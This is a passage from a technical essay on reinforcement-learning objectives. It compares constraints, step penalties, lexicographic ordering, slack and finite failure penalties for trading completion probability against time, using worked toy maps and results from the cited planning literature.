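The difference is larger when the designer forbids lotteries. Suppose Map A also has a middle route with a failure probability of 0.04 and 17 steps. It beats the long route only if λ is below 100, because it saves 3 steps but adds 0.03 to the risk of failure. It beats the short route only if λ is above 200, because it takes 12 more steps but removes 0.06 of the risk. No λ satisfies both conditions, so no step penalty makes the middle route the best.

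An agent that can randomise doesn't need the middle route. Taking the short route in a third of runs and the long route in the rest also gives a 4% failure rate, and averages 15 steps instead of 17. But if the robot has to take the same route every time, the middle route is the best one under a failure limit of 5%, because the long route takes 20 steps and the short route exceeds the limit. Without randomisation, the problem has a duality gap of 3.67 steps, since the best lower bound from any penalty weight is still 13.33 steps, the average for the best mixture within the limit.

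One reason to forbid lotteries, according to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, is that engineers would struggle to explain why a particular passenger got the dangerous road, even if they made the lottery reproducible by controlling the random numbers. But without lotteries, the best policy is hard to find, and even checking whether any policy meets a set of bounds is NP-hard. The post's proof turns the problem of whether a tour of a network can visit every point exactly once into a pair of bounds on when the agent returns to its start.

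The middle route shows a general limitation of weighted sums, which *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) discusses for deep learning. Its smallest example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The answer is the point where sin x = ε. Minimising cos x + c sin x never gives this answer. Any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the constraint, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos x as large as possible. Minimising a weighted sum misses every trade-off that lies in an outward bulge of the trade-off curve, as the middle route does. A designer would have to solve the constrained problem first to know whether the curve bulges near the chosen bound.

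A designer can still use a penalty to guarantee that the agent respects a bound. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and calculates how large a penalty is sufficient. On Map A, a failure ends the run and incurs a penalty λ. Waiting takes 100 steps and never fails, so the best penalised policy must satisfy expected steps + λ × failure probability ≤ 100. Every policy takes at least one step, so the best policy's failure probability is at most 99/λ. A penalty of 4,950 therefore guarantees that it fails at most 2% of the time.

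That penalty is about 30 times the one at which the long route becomes best. The excess does no harm here, because the robot still takes the long route. For a bound of 0.5%, however, the same calculation gives a penalty of 19,800. The robot then waits in every run, whereas under the constrained optimum it would set off in half of them.

### A task that no fixed weights can specify

On Map A, the long route is a tolerable substitute for the best mixture. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed combination of rewards produces an acceptable policy. A monitoring robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible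 at the base.

A robot that chooses between its two moves with equal probability spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal. Suppose the designer replaces the requirements with weights, so that the robot earns 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in the first region and λ₂ for each step in the second. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in the region with that weight forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same, including one that never visits the second region.

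Every policy is optimal under the weights (1, 1), including the right one. The example is therefore consistent with strong duality, but finding the right policy among them is still the original problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches a related conclusion for a broader class of goals that includes constrained MDPs. It shows that a reward that depends only on states and actions, and stays the same over time, cannot express these goals.

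Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by letting the weights change while the robot works. They add the weights (the multipliers) to the state and use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy that gives the best behaviour for every combination of them. Many algorithms adjust multipliers during training, sometimes with unstable results, but in this method the robot keeps adjusting them after training. The weight of a region rises while the robot spends less time there than required and falls while it spends more.

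The same rule produces the best mixture on Map A. Suppose the robot makes many trips and, after each one, changes λ in proportion to the route's failure probability minus 0.02. A trip on the short route raises λ by 0.08 units, and a trip on the long route lowers it by 0.01. The robot takes the short route when λ is below 166.7 and the long route when it is above. It therefore settles into one short trip for every eight long ones, which is the 1/9 mixture. It doesn't need to choose routes at random, because λ keeps track of how much risk it has already used.

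Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability 1 and the reward comes close to the optimum. In a larger version of the monitoring task, the robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. Because the guarantee covers long-run averages, it suits a monitoring robot or a fleet that makes thousands of deliveries. If a robot makes only a single trip, the multiplier has no time to adjust.

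More recent work returns to a fixed reward by moving the changing part into the state. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) add the accumulated constraint violation to the state and use it to set how heavily a further violation counts. The learner then maximises a single number by standard methods. They prove that the reward lost while learning and the total violation both grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average of each per step shrinks towards zero. A penalty can therefore replace a constraint if it may depend on past events, which a fixed step penalty cannot.

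### Stating a bound or stating a price

As shown earlier, a 2% failure bound gives the same failure rate on Maps A and B, whereas a step penalty of 0.5 does not. However, the number of steps that avoiding one failure is worth stays at 402 on both maps under the penalty, but rises tenfold from one map to the other under the bound.

| What the designer fixes | Quantity | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
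| Failure bound of 2% | Failure rate | 2% | 2% |
| | Steps saved per extra failure | 167 | 1,667 |
| Step penalty of 0.5 | Failure rate | 1% | 10% |
| | Price in steps per failure | 402 | 402 |

A designer who cares about the failure rate can use the same bound on every map but has to find a new penalty weight for each one.

Ramirez and colleagues give two examples of this search. In the first, a neural network had to be trained with at least half of its parameters removed. Finding a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one. In the second, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of 20 penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. A method that adjusted the multiplier during training hit it at 15 of 20 adjustment speeds, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74%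 for the penalty that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty. Neither task involves an agent acting over time, so the results illustrate the tuning problem but provide little evidence about how well constrained agents learn.

They also argue that constraints improve accountability. Anyone can check whether a system meets a 2% limit, and raising the limit to 5% visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

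A bound does not show how much time is traded for safety. If each step on Map A takes a second, the robot under the 2% bound accepts one extra crash for every 167 seconds it saves. A company that would approve a 2% limit might object to that trade. Tightening the bound can make each avoided failure take far more time. At 1.1%, the average run takes 19.8 steps. At 0.9%, even the long route is too dangerous to take every time, so the best policy waits out the deadline in one run out of ten, and the average rises to 28 steps. Avoiding a failure now takes 8,000 steps instead of 167, which a designer would not have expected from comparing only 1.1% with 0.9%.

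The case for stating an exchange rate openly fits Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the requirements a goal must meet for this to be true. A designer whose goals meet these requirements has an exchange rate between time and failure, and can write it down for others to challenge.

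An explicit crash penalty also avoids waste. Suppose a company makes equal numbers of trips on Maps A and B, with a 2% bound on each. A pair of trips, one on each map, takes 201.7 steps on average. If the robot instead always took the long route on Map A and took more risk on Map B, the failure rates would be 1% and 3%. The number of crashes would stay the same, but a pair of trips would take only 186.7 steps. Separate bounds prevent this exchange because they in effect set the penalty for a crash at 167 steps on Map A and 1,667 on Map B.

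A defender of bounds can reply that a single 2% limit on the average of all trips would achieve the same saving, and that customers on Map B may have good reason to object to a 3% risk. The more basic reply is that many designers have no exchange rate to state. Ramirez and colleagues point out that requirements often come from outside as thresholds, such as an acceptable level of safety, and they recommend constraints when these are non-negotiable. They accept penalties for softer preferences, where a hard limit would draw a sharper line than the problem warrants. A 2% limit, for example, would reject a failure rate of 2.1% and accept one of 1.9%, though the two seem almost equally tolerable.

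A designer who starts from a bound can still examine the penalty it implies, because solving the constrained problem also gives that penalty. On Map A, it is 167 steps per crash. A designer who thinks this is far too low can tighten the bound to 1%, and the robot will take the long route every time.

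## What does it mean to rank completion above speed?

A failure bound still requires the designer to choose a number, and a good choice depends on what the map allows. On Map A, a limit even slightly below 1% makes the robot sit out some of its runs. A designer who doesn't know what is achievable can ask for the best available instead:

1. Maximise the goal probability.
2. Among the policies that tie for the maximum, minimise the expected time.

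Ranking completion above speed is a lexicographic order. It works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. On Map A, the long route has the highest goal probability, so it ranks first regardless of how long it takes. It also ranks first on Map B, where the probabilities are the same as on Map A, and on a map a hundred times the size of Map A. The designer doesn't set a weight or a limit.

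Speed matters only when policies are equally likely to reach the goal, but such ties are common. The long route on Map A takes 20 steps and the deadline is 100, so a robot could stand still for 80 steps, then set off and still succeed 99% of the time. An agent that only maximised its chance of success would have no reason to leave promptly. Minimising time among the tied policies removes this delay.

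Ranking completion above speed gives the same result as setting the completion bound at the highest achievable goal probability. With the bound there, the agent gains nothing by choosing between policies at random, because a mixture can reach the maximum only if every policy in it does, and the fastest of those policies is at least as fast as the mixture.

### Why no single number can express this order

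Suppose a function u assigns a real number to every combination of goal probability and time, with higher numbers for better combinations. At any goal probability p, 5 steps is better than 20, so u(p, 5) is greater than u(p, 20), and the two values bound an interval. The intervals for different probabilities cannot overlap, because 20 steps at a higher probability must still score above 5 steps at a lower one.

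Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each p would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because the fractions can be numbered one after another in an endless list and the probabilities between 0 and 1 cannot. Therefore no such u exists.

This argument requires a continuum of probabilities. A single task with finitely many states has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in a given state, and a penalty only has to pick out the best of them, without reproducing the whole ranking. Kolobov and colleagues prove that in any given task with dead ends, every large enough finite penalty for ending in one selects the same policies as the lexicographic order. In their three-state example, the threshold is 4, the penalty at which the two actions tied.

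Suppose every run that misses the goal incurs a penalty of D steps, whether the robot crashes or runs out of time. The long route scores better only if D exceeds the number of steps the short route saves per extra failure, which is 167 on Map A and 1,667 on Map B. This threshold has no upper limit across tasks, so any fixed D will be too small on a sufficiently long map, or on one where the safer route is only slightly safer.

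For a single known task, guessing a large penalty can work well. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty, D, but they find it easy to guess from looking at a problem. On 21 benchmark problems, D = 500 always produced a lexicographically optimal policy, and computing it was at least ten times faster than solving the lexicographic problem directly with their method. Raising D to 500 million made the computation at most 1.5 times as long, largely because their planner could recognise most dead ends in advance.

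### What the order assumes about preferences

The usual justification for maximising a single number is the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and has four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers p to q and q to r also prefers p to r.
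- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Of the axioms of expected utility theory, ranking completion above speed violates only continuity. Let p be arriving in 5 steps, q arriving in 20 steps and r never arriving. Continuity requires some gamble between p and r to be exactly as good as q. But any gamble with a chance of r is worse than q, and without that chance the gamble is just p, which is better than q.

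Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can still be represented by expected utility, if each outcome receives a list of numbers and the lists are compared lexicographically. His theorem does not specify how long the lists must be. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends the theorem to MDPs and identifies a case in which two numbers are enough.

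Under an additional axiom, called Safety First, one outcome is so bad that any lottery with a chance of it, however small, is worse than every lottery without it. Continuity still holds among the remaining outcomes. Under these assumptions, a person compares lotteries first by the probability of avoiding the bad outcome, and then by expected utility given that it is avoided. To rank completion first, the designer has to treat every run that misses the goal as the bad outcome. If only crashes counted, waiting would be the best policy on Map A.

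For tasks that unfold over time, Shakerinava and colleagues also assume memorylessness, meaning past events do not affect preferences about what should happen next unless an event has already settled the outcome. They show that the utility of a sequence of events can then be computed one event at a time, as in an ordinary MDP, but with lists of numbers as rewards and matrices in place of the discount factor.

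Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, with a lexicographic order, some deterministic policy is optimal from every state, which is not generally true of constrained MDPs. The delivery robot in the earlier example then has no risk allowance to share between storms and clear days, so it maximizes its probability of reaching the goal from whatever state it is in. They trace the difference to the axioms, since constrained MDPs violate independence as well as continuity.

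This proof assumes that every objective is discounted, so it does not cover goal probability, which is an undiscounted total. Discounting goal probability would undermine the ranking of completion above speed. With γ = 0.99, the discounted goal probability on Map A is about 0.81 for the long route (0.99 × 0.99²⁰) and 0.86 for the short one (0.90 × 0.99⁵). An agent that ranked this quantity first would take the short route and fail in 10% of runs. Kolobov and colleagues prove separately that a deterministic lexicographic optimum exists for undiscounted goal-directed tasks, provided that policies that may never reach the goal have an infinite expected cost.

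The axioms show that a strict priority can be coherent, but they don't show that a designer should have one. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

### Which runs count towards the time?

When some runs fail, "minimise the expected time" can refer to all runs or only to those that reach the goal. The average cost over successful runs is called the conditional cost, or the conditional time if each step costs 1.

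Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, proposed maximising the goal probability and then minimising the conditional cost. He called problems with this objective S3P, from the initials of the title. His main example has a start, a goal, a dead end and an intermediate state. From the intermediate state, a step that costs 1 leads to the goal or the dead end with equal probability. The agent has four actions at the start:

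- Action 1 costs 1 and leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to the intermediate state with probability 0.1.
- Action 2 has the same effects but costs 2.
- Action 3 costs −1, so it pays the agent. It leads to the dead end with probability 0.9 and to the intermediate state with probability 0.1.
- Action I leaves the agent at the start, where it can repeat the action forever.

| Action at the start | Goal probability | Expected cost, all runs | Conditional cost |
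|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Action 2 | 0.95 | 2.1 | 2.05 |
| Action 3 | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Action I, forever | 0 | infinite | undefined |

(The paper gives 1.85 for the conditional cost of action 2, but its own fraction, 1.95/0.95, equals 2.05.)

An agent that minimises expected cost chooses action 3 and reaches the goal in 5% of runs, although it could reach the goal in 95%. The S3P criterion excludes action 3 because it has a low probability of reaching the goal, and then prefers action 1 to action 2.

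The example does not need a negative cost. Action 3 would have the lowest expected cost as long as its own cost was below 1, because staying in the dead end costs nothing. If each step there cost 1 instead, all four policies would have infinite expected cost. Ordinary cost minimisation could not distinguish them, but the S3P criterion would still give the same answer.

Kolobov and colleagues arrived at the same ordering from the idea of an infinite penalty. In their example, an expedition to the summit of Everest, death has an infinite cost and no plan removes the risk, so every plan has an infinite expected cost. They therefore compare plans by probability of success, and then by expected cost given success. They call this class of problems iSSPUDE, for stochastic shortest-path problems with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty. iSSPUDE requires policies that may never reach the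 goal to have an infinite expected cost, but S3P has no such restriction.

Discounting also keeps the total cost finite, but it doesn't always lead to the same policy. Teichteil-Königsbuch tested this in a grid where doors could close permanently behind the agent and raise the cost of all later moves. The safer, more direct route to the goal had the larger cost increase after a failure. Planners that minimised discounted cost accepted a lower probability of reaching the goal in order to reduce the cost of failures, even with a discount factor above 0.99. In a second version, both routes had the same probability of reaching the goal. The planners then achieved the maximum probability but chose the route with the lower cost in failed runs, although successful runs cost much more on that route.

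Teichteil-Königsbuch regarded the cost of failed runs as a distraction in 2012, but five years later he co-authored a paper that counts it. In *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017) propose the min-cost-given-max-probability criterion (MCMP), which chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost among those with the highest goal probability. The expected cost includes costs incurred on the way to a dead end. They describe this as perhaps a more natural criterion, and their algorithms were up to ten times faster than earlier ones.

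The two criteria can disagree. Suppose a robot can take a northern or a southern road, each with an 80% chance of success.

| Road | Steps if it succeeds | Steps before it fails | Conditional time | Expected time, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| South | 18 | 50 | 18 | 24.4 |

S3P and iSSPUDE select the southern road, and MCMP selects the northern one. A customer who gets a refund for a lost parcel may care only about how long successful deliveries take. The company also pays for the battery and the driver's supervision in failed runs, so MCMP suits it better. MCMP favours policies whose failures come early, but only among policies that fail equally often.

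### Finding the policy in two stages

The lexicographic order suggests a simple computation. The planner first finds P*(s), the highest goal probability achievable from each state s. P* is 1 at the goal and 0 in a dead end, and elsewhere it satisfies:

P*(s) = maximum over actions a of the sum over next states s′ of T(s, a, s′) × P*(s′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The planner then discards every action that does not achieve this maximum and searches for the fastest policy that uses only the remaining actions.

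In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, P*, the best achievable probability of reaching the goal, is 0.95 at the start and 0.5 in the intermediate state. Action 3 gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the planner discards it. Actions 1 and 2 both give 0.95, and so does action I, because it returns the agent to the start, where P* is still 0.95. Taking action I once doesn't lower the agent's chance of reaching the goal, but an agent that always chooses it never gets there.

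Discarding inferior actions is therefore not enough. If the planner then picked one of the remaining actions at random and stuck to it, the agent could idle forever, even though the objective was meant to put completion first.

The second stage solves this by adjusting the transition probabilities:

new probability of moving from s to s′ = T(s, a, s′) × P*(s′) / P*(s)

This is the probability of the move given that the run ends at the goal, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. For action 1, the probability of going straight to the goal becomes 0.9 × 1/0.95 = 0.947, and the probability of going to the intermediate state becomes 0.1 × 0.5/0.95 = 0.053. From there, the agent always reaches the goal, because the model no longer has dead ends. The expected cost is 1 + 0.053 × 1 = 1.05, the same as the conditional cost in the table.

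If each use of action I costs something, choosing it forever now has an infinite cost, so a planner that minimises cost will reject it. Teichteil-Königsbuch's algorithm therefore requires every step outside the goal to have a strictly positive cost, although his definition of the problem allows zero and negative costs. A cost measured in time meets this requirement automatically.

Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bi-objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* that the method works when the cost is the number of steps. A policy built from the remaining actions achieves the highest goal probability in the original model exactly when it reaches the goal with probability 1 in the adjusted model. Both stages run in time polynomial in the model's size, and existing software can perform them.

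The paper contrasts this with a task whose first objective is to stay out of bad states forever. In that task, every policy that uses only the remaining actions is optimal for the first objective, because the agent can loop forever without entering a bad state. Loops are a problem only when the agent has to reach a goal.

They tested the method on Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which a robot crosses slippery ice to a target without falling into holes. They compared it with strategies from Storm, a program that computes exact probabilities for such problems. Storm maximised only the probability of reaching the target. In one layout, its strategy kept the robot circling on the left until a slip carried it out. Successful runs took 345 steps on average, compared with 34 for the two-stage method, which reached the target with the same probability.

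The researchers then generated 100 random layouts of 10 by 10 squares. Four of them show the range of results:

| Highest goal probability | Shortest path | Average steps, Storm | Average steps, two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 9 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| 0.52 | 18 | 629 | 300 |
| 0.91 | 10 | 5,880 | 11.5 |
| 0.91 | 5 | 149,358 | 12.9 |

The averages cover only runs that reach the target. Storm's strategies took at least twice as many steps in about 90% of the layouts, at least 10 times as many in 69%, and at least 1,000 times as many in 23%. Storm worked as specified, so the extra steps show how much idling can result when a designer asks only for completion.

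The two-stage method can also be slow, because it accepts any delay to avoid a hole. In the layout where it averaged 34 steps, the shortest path had 10. At one square, the robot repeatedly moves up and comes back, waiting for a sideways slip to carry it right, because a deliberate move right could drop it into the hole below. Russell and Norvig's agent did the same beside the −1 exit when its step penalty was very small.

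### Tasks that the agent can partly complete

The conditional cost excludes what happens after success becomes impossible, so neither S3P nor iSSPUDE gives the agent any reason to behave sensibly in a dead end. This may not matter for a robot with a single destination, but a robot that has to inspect three offices and finds one locked should still inspect the other two.

Designers can describe such tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One such statement is "avoid the fire exit until you have visited room 1". The co-safe part of the language covers tasks that the agent can complete in a finite time. *Optimal and Dynamic Planning for Markov Decision Processes with Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2014) presented a planner for these tasks, which was deployed on a mobile service robot. The planner minimised cost only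 where the robot was certain to be able to complete the task.

They removed this restriction in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, which ranks three objectives:

1. Maximise the probability of completing the task.
2. Maximise progress towards completing it.
3. Minimise the expected time or other cost.

To measure the first two, the planner converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram whose states record which parts of the task the robot has completed. It adds the automaton's state to the state of the MDP, so completing the task means reaching a particular set of states. Progress is how much the robot reduces its distance from completion, measured along the automaton's transitions. A transition that more situations can trigger counts as shorter, on the assumption that it is easier to trigger.

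The order of the three objectives matters. If cost came first, the robot could gain by quickly making the task impossible. If progress came first, it might choose a plan that usually gets close to the end but can never finish.

The planner first computes the highest achievable probability of completion, p. Among the policies that achieve p, it finds the greatest expected progress, r, and then minimises cost among those that achieve both. A deterministic policy is enough here because each constraint is set at the best achievable value.

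Lacerda and colleagues tested this on a model of a six-room office. The robot had to visit three of the rooms without first entering a location that blocked a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9, and if the robot took one direct passage, it had a 20% risk of ending up at the fire exit.

Under the resulting policy, the robot takes a detour around this passage. If it finds a door closed, it goes on to the nearest room it has not yet visited. It completes the whole task with probability 0.729, the chance that all three doors are open. Using the risky passage once on the way to the remaining rooms would reduce this to about 0.58. The expected time is 11.8 minutes over all runs, with 13.8 minutes for successful runs and 6.42 minutes for failed ones. Failed runs are shorter because the robot travels less far when it finds rooms closed.

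The third objective counts time in failed runs, as MCMP does, but stops counting once no further progress is possible. Lacerda and colleagues calculate the conditional times for success and failure afterwards, because a single average can hide a large difference between them. They warn against minimising the conditional time for success on its own, since a policy could then be very fast when it succeeds but still fail most of the time.

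The computation took about nine minutes, mostly on progress and cost. Finding the highest probability of completion took about a second. The researchers considered the computation too slow for such a small model, although the robot can follow the finished policy with almost no further computation. *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* introduced another algorithm for optimising the three objectives in order.

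With a lexicographic order, the designer does not have to weigh completion against speed, but the planner still needs a progress measure to compare incomplete results. Counting transitions in an automaton does not show whether an unchecked server room matters more than an unchecked storage cupboard. If the server room matters more, the designer has to give the rooms different values or rank them as well.

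## How much delay is a small gain in success worth?

Suppose a surveyor finds a detour on Map A that takes 90 steps and succeeds in 99.1% of runs, while the long route takes 20 steps and succeeds in 99%. An agent that ranks completion strictly above speed takes the detour. Over 1,000 runs, it takes 70,000 extra steps to prevent one failure. By comparison, choosing the long route over the short one adds only 167 steps per failure prevented. If the deadline allowed it, the agent would still choose the detour if it took 9,000 steps, or if it raised the success rate by only 0.0001.

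Crispino, Freire and Delgado give an everyday example in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*. At 11 in the morning, someone at home has to reach an airport by 11 at night. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, and leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998. A lexicographic planner leaves now. It gives up two hours at home to raise the probability of success by 0.001, a rate of 2,000 hours per missed flight avoided.

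*GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) makes the case with the example of a river that ends in a waterfall. A person can walk up to 9,999 metres upstream and then swim across, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Each attempt to swim forward succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the current carries the swimmer one square downstream. Suppose that crossing takes four successful strokes and that each metre walked adds one square between the swimmer and the waterfall. The risk of drowning is then about 1 in 62,000 after a walk of 10 metres and about 1 in 100 billion after 20 metres. The lexicographic agent still walks all 10,000 metres, because only the bridge guarantees a safe crossing.

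Their first theorem generalises the example. For any delay and any gain in goal probability, there is a problem in which the lexicographic order favours adding more than that delay for less than that gain. The proof uses only two actions. One reaches the goal with certainty at a huge cost, and the other reaches it with probability just below 1 at a cost of 1.

### Allowing some slack

In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) consider a strict order too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large saving. They add slack, which is the loss on a higher-ranked objective that the designer permits to improve a lower-ranked one.

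Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, distinguish slack on the whole run from slack on each decision. Global slack limits the total loss, measured from the start state. If P* is the highest achievable goal probability and σ is the global slack, the problem becomes:

minimise (expected time) subject to (goal probability) ≥ P* − σ

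With the detour available, P* on Map A is 0.991. A slack of 0.005 lowers the requirement to 0.986, which allows the long route again but not the short one. A robot that has to choose a single route therefore takes the long route and saves 70 steps. Slack also keeps the robot's choice from depending on differences too small to measure easily. A designer would need about 75,000 trial runs on each route to separate success probabilities of 0.990 and 0.991 by two standard errors.

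This is a completion bound that the planner calculates from the best result possible on the map. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), whose method Miura and colleagues describe, solve such problems as a series of constrained MDPs. The planner finds the best value of the first objective, optimises the second while keeping the first within its slack, and continues down the list. Unlike a fixed bound, this limit can always be met, because the best policy for the first objective satisfies it.

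With slack, as in constrained MDPs, the best policy may involve choosing at random. If the robot may randomise its route, it should take the short route with probability 2/45 and the long route otherwise. This uses all the slack and averages 19.3 steps. With three ranked objectives, more slack on the first can worsen the third. Miura and colleagues explain that more slack may allow a better result on the second objective, which then becomes a stricter requirement when the planner optimises the third.

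In Wray and colleagues' application, a car can drive itself on some roads. While the driver is alert, minimizing travel time ranks first, with a slack of 10 seconds, so the planner can add up to 10 seconds to the trip to use roads where the car drives itself. When the driver is tired, reducing the effort of manual driving ranks first. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used lexicographic preferences with slack to reduce negative side effects, the harm an agent does because its model omits part of the world.

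Slack lets the robot give up a small gain in success to save time, but any gain larger than the slack still outweighs any delay. Suppose a perfectly safe bridge opens on Map A, with a path of 1,000 steps, and the designer removes the deadline. P* rises to 1, so a slack of 0.005 now requires a goal probability of at least 0.995. Neither the long route nor the detour meets this requirement on its own. A robot limited to one route therefore always takes the bridge. One that can randomise takes the bridge in four runs out of nine and the detour in the rest, averaging 494 steps. Adding the bridge makes the robot at least 24 times slower, even though the other routes are as safe as before.

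### Slack at every step

Local slack applies to each decision separately. In each state, the planner keeps every action whose value is within η of the best, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. It then chooses among these actions by the next objective. This is easier to compute than global slack and gives a deterministic policy.

The assumption that the agent acts optimally afterwards is wrong if it uses its slack again at the next step. Suppose a robot passes 50 doorways and can save time at each by cutting the corner, with a 0.5% risk of crashing each time. A local slack of 0.005 permits every shortcut, since each on its own lowers the chance of success by at most 0.005. A robot that takes them all reaches the goal in 77.8% of runs (0.995⁵⁰).

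Wray and colleagues bound the total loss for discounted objectives. An agent that gives up η at every step loses at most η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ), so they set η = (1 − γ)σ to keep the total within σ. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.005, η is 0.00005. Goal probability is not discounted, but a deadline of 100 steps gives the same η, because 100 losses of 0.00005 add up to 0.005. Without discounting or a deadline, no positive η guarantees that the total stays within σ.

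The safe setting can leave nearly all of the slack unused. On Map A, the robot makes its only real choice at the start, where choosing the long route over the detour lowers the goal probability by 0.001. That is well within a total slack of 0.005 but 20 times the local limit, so the robot takes the detour. Wray and colleagues describe their formula as a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax in practice. Pineda and colleagues proved that policies found with local slack can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy under global slack.

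Miura and colleagues compared local and global slack in a simulated search for a survivor, where rescue time ranked above fuel. Increasing the local slack changed the results in sudden jumps. Global slack, with randomised policies, allowed a finer balance between time and fuel.

### Enough success

A designer can instead set a threshold for the goal probability and ignore any improvement above it. The agent first maximises the smaller of its goal probability and the threshold, and then minimises time. With a threshold of 0.98, the detour and the long route both count as 0.98, so a robot limited to one route takes the long route because it is faster. Opening the 1,000-step bridge doesn't change this choice, because the long route still meets the threshold.

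A threshold is equivalent to a completion bound if some policy can reach it. If no policy can, the problem with the bound has no solution, but the agent with a threshold still maximises its goal probability, as it would under the strict order, and gives no warning that it is doing so. On Map A, even the detour falls short of a threshold of 0.995, so the robot takes the detour and again uses 70,000 steps per failure avoided.

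Roche, Watanabe and Chanel let a human operator set the minimum goal probability and then minimise the conditional cost in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*. Their example is drones sent to fight a wildfire. If a drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds do nothing to put out the fire, so the operator cares only about how often drones fail and how fast the successful ones arrive. Setting the minimum to the highest achievable probability gives the S3P criterion again.

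Under this objective, the best action can depend on the cost already spent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can repeat a cautious action that costs 5 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1, with no risk of a dead end. It can also gamble once, at a cost of 1, with a 60% chance of reaching the goal and a 40% chance of a dead end. Three cautious attempts followed by the gamble succeed in 71% of runs, with a conditional cost of 13.6. An agent that chooses between the two actions with the same probabilities at every attempt has a conditional cost of 14.7 at the same success rate. Gambling late lowers the conditional cost because the average includes only successful runs, so slow runs that end in a dead end don't raise it.

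### A finite price for failure

Even with slack or thresholds, there is still a point at which a tiny gain in success outweighs any delay. A finite penalty for missing the goal removes this point, because each gain is then worth only a limited delay.

Kolobov and colleagues point out that charging the penalty only in dead ends can make a state with a chance of reaching the goal count as worse than a dead end. Let the penalty D be 100, and take a state whose only action has cost 1.01 and leads to the goal with probability 0.01 and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost there is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, compared with 100 in a dead end. Raising D does not help, because the same example works for any D with a suitable action cost. They therefore let the agent give up and take the penalty D whenever its expected cost of continuing reaches D, which means that D also limits how much effort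 the goal is worth.

With D measured in steps, the best plans on the two maps are:

| Best plan | Map A with detour | Map B with detour |
|---|---|---|
| Give up at once | D below 5.6 | D below 56 |
| Short route | 5.6 to 167 | 56 to 1,667 |
| Long route | 167 to 70,000 | 1,667 to 700,000 |
| Detour | above 70,000 | above 700,000 |

The earlier limitation remains when the agent can give up. A large enough D gives the highest goal probability in any one task, but no single D does so in every task. Freire and Delgado prove both claims. To see why the second holds, suppose a safe route has a cost above D, so the agent would rather give up than take it. A gamble that succeeds with probability p and has a cost below p × D is better than giving up, because its total cost, including the expected penalty of (1 − p) × D, is below D.

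They prove similar results for discounting. In any given problem, a discount factor close enough to 1, with a suitable reward at the goal, favours the policy that is more likely to reach the goal, but no single factor does so in every problem.

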